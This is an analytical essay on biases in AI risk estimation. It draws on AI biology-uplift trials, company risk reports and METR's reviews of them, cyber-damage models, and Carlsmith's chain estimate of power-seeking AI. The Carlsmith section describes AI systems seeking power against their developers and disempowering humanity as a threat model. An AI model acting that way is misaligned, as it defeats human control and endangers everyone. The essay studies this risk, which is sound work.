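Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but no instruction beyond safety and general training in using AI. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

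The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. These included Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under ASL-3 a month earlier. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
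| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The forecast for the AI group was about five times the actual figure, and the forecast for the internet group was nearly double. An analyst who used the AI group's 27% forecast as one factor in a chain would have overstated that factor about fivefold without meaning to be cautious.

AI may still have helped. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that combined all the tasks. They used it to estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

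So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is more informative about large effects. A rough confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 in favour of the AI group. Murray and colleagues mention that Righetti's estimates start from hypothetical findings, such as AI raising the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. If the three tasks are a fair stand-in for that ability, the trial counts against an effect of that size from mid-2025 models.

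The tasks only partly represent a real attack, though. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biological laboratory. The results favoured the AI group, but with five people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance.

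The on-screen and laboratory trials are hard to compare directly because answering a question correctly is a different outcome from growing cells. Still, both suggest that test scores overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices with physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

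### Whether stronger models have overtaken the trials

The usual explanation for the weak laboratory result is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* using the trial's records. They looked at a cloning task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any laboratory work.

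In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) finished the task, so the problem seemed to be a lack of hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that 27 people had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. That left only 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41%.

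The AI had often given wrong advice to the people who chose wrongly. If it had advised everyone correctly, and those people were as skilled as the rest, about 25 of the 60 would have finished, roughly double the 12 who did. They may have been less able in other ways, in which case the improvement would have been smaller.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Several of the newer findings support them:

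- The *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* review cites work in which current models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus.
- Anthropic reported in 2026 that PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 with its Claude Mythos Preview model and 0.37 without it on a task of planning a biological catastrophe, a significant difference. The judges did not consider even the best plan fully workable.
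- Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test questions no longer tell models apart, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risk.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience was never much of a barrier. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, which counts against it.

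*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's newest model can carry out alone. A novice's skill would matter less if an AI could do the work itself, but a simulation leaves out the physical difficulties that stopped most people in the trial.

Results from laboratory trials of the strongest models are still scarce. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of how well novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, a rival model, rather than with the internet alone, so it could show at most what Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available. It involved no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection says it is at an early stage of laboratory trials for more capable models.

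The 2025 precautions therefore seem early, given the evidence on the models they covered. Aiming to be early may have been reasonable because models are improving so fast. A trial that starts when a model is released can take more than half a year to produce results, as this one did, and by then the company has released a stronger model.

### From skill to an attack

Risk depends on more than uplift, even when uplift is measured correctly, because the novice still has to want to attack, obtain materials and avoid arrest. Ignoring these other conditions is the last of the four cautious choices.

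The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what would follow if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. The forecasters associated that finding with a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Someone who assumed that risk rises in proportion to skill would estimate a likelihood 2.5 times as high.

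Simple arithmetic can produce such a gap. If novices account for a quarter of the existing risk and AI makes only them five times as dangerous, the total becomes 0.75 + (5 × 0.25), or twice what it was. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the example shows that the change in total risk depends on the novices' starting share.

Each cautious choice works differently in a company's threshold decision and in a model that multiplies:

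| Cautious choice | Threshold decision | Murray and colleagues' cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold treated as crossed because nobody can rule it out | Triggers safeguards | Not used |
| Model tested without safeguards | Triggers safeguards sooner | Equivalent to multiplying by 1 for access, which overstates risk if safeguards work |
| Test scores read as real ability | Triggers safeguards sooner | Can inflate several factors at once, because experts base their estimates on the scores |
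| Attacker assumed to have all other means | Triggers safeguards sooner | Mostly avoided, because the model estimates the number of attackers and the chance of each step |

### SaferAI's cyber model

SaferAI's cyber model, published in December 2025, applies the four-factor chain of the ransomware estimate (attackers, attempts, success and damage) to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each scenario, the researchers compare damage without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that can reliably solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

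The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them. Because every factor needed a separate estimate for each of five levels of AI ability, each expert had to supply about 50 sets of numbers for a single scenario, the ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms.

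That was too much work to repeat eight times, so for the remaining scenarios the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 1.

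The simulated experts were within 6% of the people on probabilities, on average, but up to 70% lower on quantities. These gaps also compound, so if the simulated experts were 70% lower on all three quantities, their total would be 37 times lower. In the ransomware scenario, the people's estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. Murray and colleagues therefore think their results for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

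The best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates, and cutting off the upper tail of a skewed range lowers its mean even if the most likely value stays the same.

The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, taking all the factors in each round from the same expert so that a pessimist's estimates stayed together. Suppose one expert estimates two factors at 1 each and another estimates both at 3. Multiplying the average estimates gives 2 × 2 = 4, but multiplying each expert's own estimates gives 1 and 9, which average 5.

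Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They consider the results more useful for comparing scenarios and pinpointing where experts disagree.

### Four factors, each three times too high

An invented example with the same four factors shows what the simulation avoids. Suppose the expected values are 10 gangs, 100 attempts each per year, a 5% chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success. A cautious assessor triples each one:

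```
expected:   10 gangs × 100 attempts ×  5% × $200,000  =   $10 million a year
cautious:   30 gangs × 300 attempts × 15% × $600,000  =  $810 million a year
```

Tripling each of the four factors makes the cautious total 81 times the expected one. The same multiplication gave Nichols and Zeckhauser their factor of 32. Each tripled value might look defensible, because three times the mean is the 95th percentile if the factor's uncertainty is lognormal with a log standard deviation of about 0.93.

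Now suppose the assessor carries the four distributions through a simulation instead, treating them as independent. The results would be close to these:

| Summary of yearly damage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Median | $1.8 million |
| Mean | $10 million |
| 95th percentile | $38 million |
| All four factors tripled | $810 million |

The simulation gives an expected damage of $10 million and an upper bound of $38 million. Stacking the cautious assumptions gives a figure 21 times that bound, and the true damage has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding that figure.

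The gap shrinks if the factors rise together, for example if one capable model attracts more gangs and also makes their attacks more successful. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair of factors, the mean rises to about $135 million and the 95th percentile to about $220 million. The stacked figure is then six times the expected damage instead of 81 times. A simulation that wrongly treated the factors as independent would underestimate the mean by a factor of more than 13.

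Simulation removes only the exaggeration that comes from stacking upper values. If the experts' ranges are centred three times too high on each of four factors, the simulated mean will still be 81 times too high, and the range around it will make it look carefully calibrated. The laboratory trial is a reason to worry about this, because the people who forecast that 27% of novices would succeed with AI were giving their honest expectations.

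## What makes AI risk estimates too low

AI companies rate the danger of their own models, and unlike the forecasters who expected too much of AI in the laboratory trial, they have products to protect. A high rating can lead to costly safeguards that sometimes block legitimate customers, and it can delay a release while rivals go ahead.

Estimates of the same risk can differ widely within an organisation that needs to keep launching, as they did at NASA. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights. Feynman thought the managers might have wanted to reassure the government that funded them, or sincerely believed their figure.

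There is no track record of AI catastrophes to test a company's risk rating against, so outsiders can only check how the company arrived at it. METR has done this for Anthropic several times.

### A survey of 16 employees

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main argument was that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company based this claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

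METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, describes the weaknesses of that survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen employees who all thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who thought it was 1 in 1,000.

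The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. They read in the opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model had met the threshold, counting the missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to correct this.

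METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even gentle follow-up can bias the results if it goes only to people who gave worrying answers. An employee who misread the question and answered too low would not have received a follow-up message. Nuclear operators who recheck only doses above a limit have the same problem.

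METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. The review is therefore evidence that the method behind the rating was weak, though not that the rating was wrong, and the same method might also have cleared a more dangerous model.

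### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, raised a harder question about how fast AI was speeding up its own development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

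In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but described it as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less definite in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

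In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "not yet by a factor of 2", which is literally true of 1.97 but would be equally true of 1.2.

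METR published a broader study on the same day, after working with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures:

| What METR estimated | Result |
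|---|---|
| Speed-up on Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, under other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Speed-up when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the speed-up due to AI | perhaps 80% |

Readers cannot fully check the conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Before METR had reached a conclusion, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

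Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive. Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to withhold such information, since a rival that learns how to go faster is a stronger competitor and, on Anthropic's own view of the risks, a danger. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had judged an earlier set of redactions justified on balance.

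METR also faces some pressure. Anthropic does not pay it for this work, but METR needs access, and it disclosed that criticising redactions could affect future access. Anthropic could veto publication of both the February review and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It used neither the veto nor its right to redact. METR was free to disclose that it was reviewing the February report, so outsiders would have noticed if that review had never appeared.

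On 10 November Anthropic went further than METR had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended share prospectus in which the company announced that it had met the threshold, basing this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

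A company that always played down its numbers would not have announced this before observing it. But Anthropic moved from "not yet" to "met" in under three months, and readers of the public August report had little warning of how close the figure already was.

### Five steps at half their value

Companies seldom publish a probability of catastrophe. Analysts who do often split the catastrophe into steps that must all happen and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Small underestimates then combine into a larger one, just as doubling several factors produces a large overestimate.

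Suppose a disaster requires five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the disaster is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An assessor who puts each step at 40%, half its true value, gets about 1%, which is 1/32 of the right answer. An assessor who overestimates cannot put any step above 100%, so the result can be at most about three times too high. When the steps are likely, a long chain leaves much more room for understatement than for overstatement.

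The best-known estimate of this form for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power against their developers' intentions would permanently disempower humanity. He divided this question into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. The middle column below contains his figures. The outer columns halve and double the odds of each step, so the first step's odds of about 2 to 1 become 1 to 1 or 4 to 1.

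| Step, by 2070 | Odds halved | Carlsmith's figure | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 48% | 65% | 79% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 48% | 65% | 79% |
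| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| **All six** | **0.9%** | **5%** | **18%** |

The first and last columns differ by a factor of 20, although few people could confidently say whether the third step should be 25%, 40% or 57%. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in 2022.

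### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for two decades, thinks that estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps tend to come out too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who multiply steps often fail to imagine the world in which the earlier steps have already happened, and that they avoid probabilities close to 100% even when these are right. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome.

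In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave a total of about 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were not independent. A candidate who has survived four of them is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth and sixth should be higher.

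Multiplying average success rates can make a cyberattack seem less likely to succeed than it is. Suppose an attack has nine steps, and that half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 50% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 70%, so an assessor who multiplies that rate across all nine steps gets 0.7⁹, or 4%. The true average is about 19%, because nearly all the successful attacks come from skilled gangs, which are good at every step. The assessor can avoid the error by estimating the success rate at each step only for gangs that have completed the earlier ones.

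Carlsmith avoids the crudest version of the fallacy because he conditions each step on the earlier ones and gives one of them a probability of 95%. But it is unclear whether he or anyone else can really imagine the later conditions. By his fifth step, AI systems have already caused more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. Developers who let that happen may be poor at controlling their systems, which would make the final loss of control more likely. But damage on that scale would alarm governments into acting, which would make it less likely. Yudkowsky's point is a reason to think about that world, but it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

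Reviewers of Carlsmith's work who filled in the same steps reached very different totals. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, estimated more than 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad estimated 0.00002%. Evidently, someone determined to give a high estimate can still do so using these steps.

The fallacy can also inflate a risk, if someone lists the steps needed for safety instead. Soares has argued that disaster has many routes and that avoiding it requires many things to go right. If survival needed five conditions with a 70% chance each, survival would have only a 17% chance, and the risk would be 83%. Someone too pessimistic about each condition would overstate the danger for the same reason that Yudkowsky gives for understatement. Splitting the problem both ways is a useful check, because the chance of disaster from one method and the chance of survival from the other should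 add up to 100%.

### Routes that nobody counted

Even a perfect estimate for one chain of events understates the total risk if other chains lead to the same harm. Carlsmith left out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. Righetti's figure of about 1% a year covers only epidemics started by lone attackers, so epidemics started by groups and governments would add to the total.

METR found a gap of this kind in Anthropic's February argument. Anthropic had reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, the risk from automated research was low. METR objected that AI could dramatically speed up progress by, for example, writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results, while people still chose the research direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for every other dangerous field. METR thought this was probably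 right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

Risk estimates can be too low when everyone believes a safeguard is working and so overlooks another route to harm. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in August, it retroactively revised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

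Although the gap doesn't show that any contractor sought help with a weapon, it means the earlier rating assumed protection that was partly missing. Testing a model without its safeguards avoids this error because the result doesn't depend on whether the filters are on, though such testing can look excessively cautious.

Climate scientists had a similar problem with sea levels. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, leaving out future rapid changes in ice sheet flow because nobody could yet estimate them well. The IPCC said so openly, but a reader who remembered only the range would have taken 59 centimetres as the maximum. When the IPCC included an estimate for faster ice flow in 2013, the top of its range rose to 98 centimetres.

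Analysts can also omit things that reduce a risk, such as defences that nobody has invented yet. But if their estimate is already 1 in 10,000, including a missing defence can lower it by at most 1 in 10,000, while including a missing route to catastrophe can raise it by far more.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a more general version of this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were thinking partly of physicists' arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. An argument that gives a tiny probability of disaster gives it only on the condition that the argument is sound. The full probability is:

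```
P(disaster)  =  P(disaster | argument sound)   ×  P(argument sound)
             +  P(disaster | argument flawed)  ×  P(argument flawed)
```

Suppose a careful argument puts the risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about 1 in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10 in a million. The total is therefore about eleven times the stated figure. Refining the calculation behind the 1 in a million would barely change this total. Only a better reason to trust the argument, or a better estimate of the risk if it is flawed, would help.

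Careful work sometimes contains serious flaws. In 1954 American physicists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had done correct arithmetic on an incomplete model of the reaction, which wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

Accounting for possible flaws in an argument tends to raise very small risk estimates by large factors but lower large estimates only slightly. For example, if an argument gives a risk of 20%, has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is flawed, the total is still about 18%.

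Correcting a risk estimate for the chance that its argument is flawed requires a figure for the risk if the argument fails. Nobody can calculate that figure, and anyone who wants a higher total can pick a larger one. A flawed argument may also have a true conclusion. METR thought that Anthropic's February report did not establish its conclusion, but that the conclusion seemed right given METR's own evidence. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses makes the correction smaller, because both would have to fail.

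### Forecasts that AI overtook

Estimates of AI risk usually depend on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and many of those forecasts have been too low. The participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament, who gave the extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%, also forecast nearer events. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute compared those forecasts with what happened.

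On four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the subject experts gave them 24.6%. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

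That month, Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to be hard for professional mathematicians, and the best model solved about 5% of them. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

People who follow AI closely have made similar errors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's progress substantially. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra thinks that, on a simple extrapolation, METR's findings point to much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected, including the AI 2027 team, known for its short timelines.

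Forecasters have tended to underestimate models' test scores but, at least in the laboratory trial, to overestimate what inexperienced people achieve with the models. Forecasters asked about that trial expected about five times as many novices to succeed with AI as actually did.

Faster progress also doesn't translate directly into a higher chance of catastrophe. In Carlsmith's chain, it mainly affects the first step, whether capable AI agents are feasible by 2070. Raising the probability of that step from 65% to 100% raises the overall estimate from 5% to 8%. The other steps concern what people and AI systems do once such agents are possible. An estimate with no deadline would change even less, because the agents would have arrived eventually.

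Faster AI progress could change the later steps because it leaves researchers less time to learn how to control AI systems and governments less time to respond, although better AI may also help with both. It should raise the estimate considerably if lack of time is the main difficulty, but only a little otherwise. In the tournament, accuracy on the near-term questions had no clear relationship with estimates of extinction risk, so the superforecasters' errors about AI progress are not enough to discredit their 0.38% estimate.

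Fast progress directly weakens risk assessments by making the tests too easy. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can no longer rule out that the model is dangerous, which is why Anthropic ended up relying on 16 employees instead.

### The lower number in public

People who are worried about AI may also give lower estimates than they believe, so that others take them seriously. Geoffrey Hinton told METR in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but did not usually give that figure because people he respected thought it was lower. Taking their opinions into account, he considered 10 to 20% plausible.

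Hinton's reason is reasonable, since other experts' opinions are evidence, but his public figure is lower than the one his own reasoning produced. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, described something less defensible. They accused people in AI safety who privately feared extinction of publicly supporting much milder policies than that fear implied. Soares argued in 2025 that many people worried about AI talk to officials as though their fears embarrassed them, and that stating the fears plainly works better. All three wanted much stricter limits on AI, so they had a motive to believe that many others secretly agreed with them.

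Climate research offers some independent support for the idea that professional caution can make risk estimates too low. In a 2013 paper, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism make climate researchers more willing to risk understating a danger than overstating it, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". They cited several projections that had turned out too low. If a profession punishes alarm more than complacency, its estimates could be too low without anyone intending to mislead.

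Companies also adjust their tone to their audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company's October prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Companies normally disclose business risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, but they have little reason to dwell on a catastrophe that would leave no investors alive to sue. The muted tone fits poorly with the claim that companies warn of extinction as marketing, since marketing would be most profitable in a share offering.

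When experts lower their published estimates out of deference to others, the average of those estimates also comes out too low. Suppose one expert privately thinks the risk is 50% and another thinks it is 2%. If the first defers halfway and publishes 26%, while the second publishes 2%, the published figures average 14%, although the experts' beliefs average 26%. Averaging the published figures counts the sceptic's opinion twice, because the first expert's figure already takes it into account.

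## How opposite biases combine in one estimate

People who say that AI risk estimates are biased both ways may mean that different authors err in opposite directions. Two reviewers who assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six steps got more than 77% and 0.00002%, so anyone who compares them can see that at least one was badly wrong. They may instead mean that a single estimate sets some factors too high and others too low, which readers can't tell from the total. Or they may mean that one organisation exaggerates a danger in its public warnings and understates it in the risk reports that govern its own releases.

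### Four wrong factors and a nearly right total

Imagine an assessor who estimates the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks by multiplying four factors and gets all of them wrong:

| Factor | True value | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 100 | 200 | 2 times too high |
| Chance that the model is capable enough for the attack | 8% | 2% | 4 times too low |
| Chance that the safeguards fail to stop the attacker | 30% | 10% | 3 times too low |
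| Harm per successful attack | $50 million | $500 million | 10 times too high |
| **Yearly damage** | **$120 million** | **$200 million** | **1.7 times too high** |

The two overstatements multiply to a factor of 20 and the two understatements to a factor of 12, so the estimate is 20/12, or about 1.7, times the true value, and few risk estimates are that accurate.

Now a reviewer notices that $500 million per attack is implausible and corrects it to $50 million. The new total is $20 million, which is six times too low. Most of the other single corrections make things worse too:

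| The only factor corrected | New total | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | $100 million | 1.2 times too low |
| Model capability | $800 million | 6.7 times too high |
| Safeguard failure | $600 million | 5 times too high |
| Harm | $20 million | 6 times too low |

If the developer tolerates up to $100 million of damage a year, the model is over the limit. The original estimate is also over it, but correcting only the harm figure brings the estimate below it. A reviewer who looks only for exaggeration would correct the figures for attackers and harm, and the resulting estimate would be 12 times too low.

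Even the nearly right total can send money to the wrong safeguard. Suppose the developer can afford either a better filter, which cuts the chance of safeguard failure to 5%, or an emergency plan, which cuts the harm per attack to $40 million:

| Measure | Saving according to the estimate | True saving |
|---|---|---|
| Better filter | $100 million a year | $100 million a year |
| Emergency plan | $184 million a year | $24 million a year |

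The developer buys the plan and gets only a quarter of the benefit it could have had. The errors affect the choice because each measure brings a factor down to a fixed level, so the measure's value depends on where the factor started. If each measure halved its factor instead, the errors would not affect the choice, because halving any factor halves the total.

El-Shanawany, who showed how cautious failure rates hide the danger of maintenance, compares caution in risk models to pushing down a lump in a carpet, which then pops up somewhere else. He says such errors last partly because an analyst can nearly always find a cautious number that few people will challenge, while a best estimate is more likely to be criticized. Analysts who have been cautious about every accident they know of may also come to believe they have allowed for the ones they missed.

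### Deaths near a reactor

Nuclear power is the best historical parallel, because analysts estimated both how often severe reactor accidents would happen and how many people they would kill. In 1982 Sandia National Laboratories, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calculated "early fatalities", the deaths that high radiation doses cause soon after an accident. For its most severe category of accident, it estimated 92 early fatalities at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and 45 at Surry in Virginia.

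Thirty years later, NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* (2012) put the risk of early fatalities at both plants at essentially zero. The newer study modelled particular accidents hour by hour, where the older one had assumed that everything failed quickly:

| | 1982, most severe category | 2012, without the extra emergency equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive material starts to escape | After 1.5 hours | After 3.5 to 45 hours |
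| Share of the core's iodine that escapes | 45% | Mostly 2% or less, at most 16% |
| Share of the core's caesium that escapes | 67% | About 2% or less |

In the newer calculations, most people close to the plant leave before or shortly after the radioactive plume arrives. Much of the change comes from decades of research, which found that some routes to a large, early release were extremely unlikely or physically impossible. But NRC also studied fewer kinds of accident. With two exceptions, it left out accidents it expected less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year), or less than once in 10 million for accidents that bypass the containment building. NRC's later analyses, completed in 2017, allowed for uncertainty in the inputs and again found essentially zero early deaths, though they covered only one accident scenario per plant.

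The 2011 Fukushima disaster tested some of the modelling. In the comparable scenario, the NRC had assumed that a steam-driven pump would cool the core for about five hours after the plant lost power. At Fukushima such pumps ran for about 70 hours in one reactor and 21 in another, so the model was too pessimistic on this point. But the long running time also heated the containment more than the model predicted, and the extra pressure probably forced hydrogen into the reactor buildings, where it exploded. Because of its cautious assumption about the pumps, the model had missed this way for the accident to get worse.

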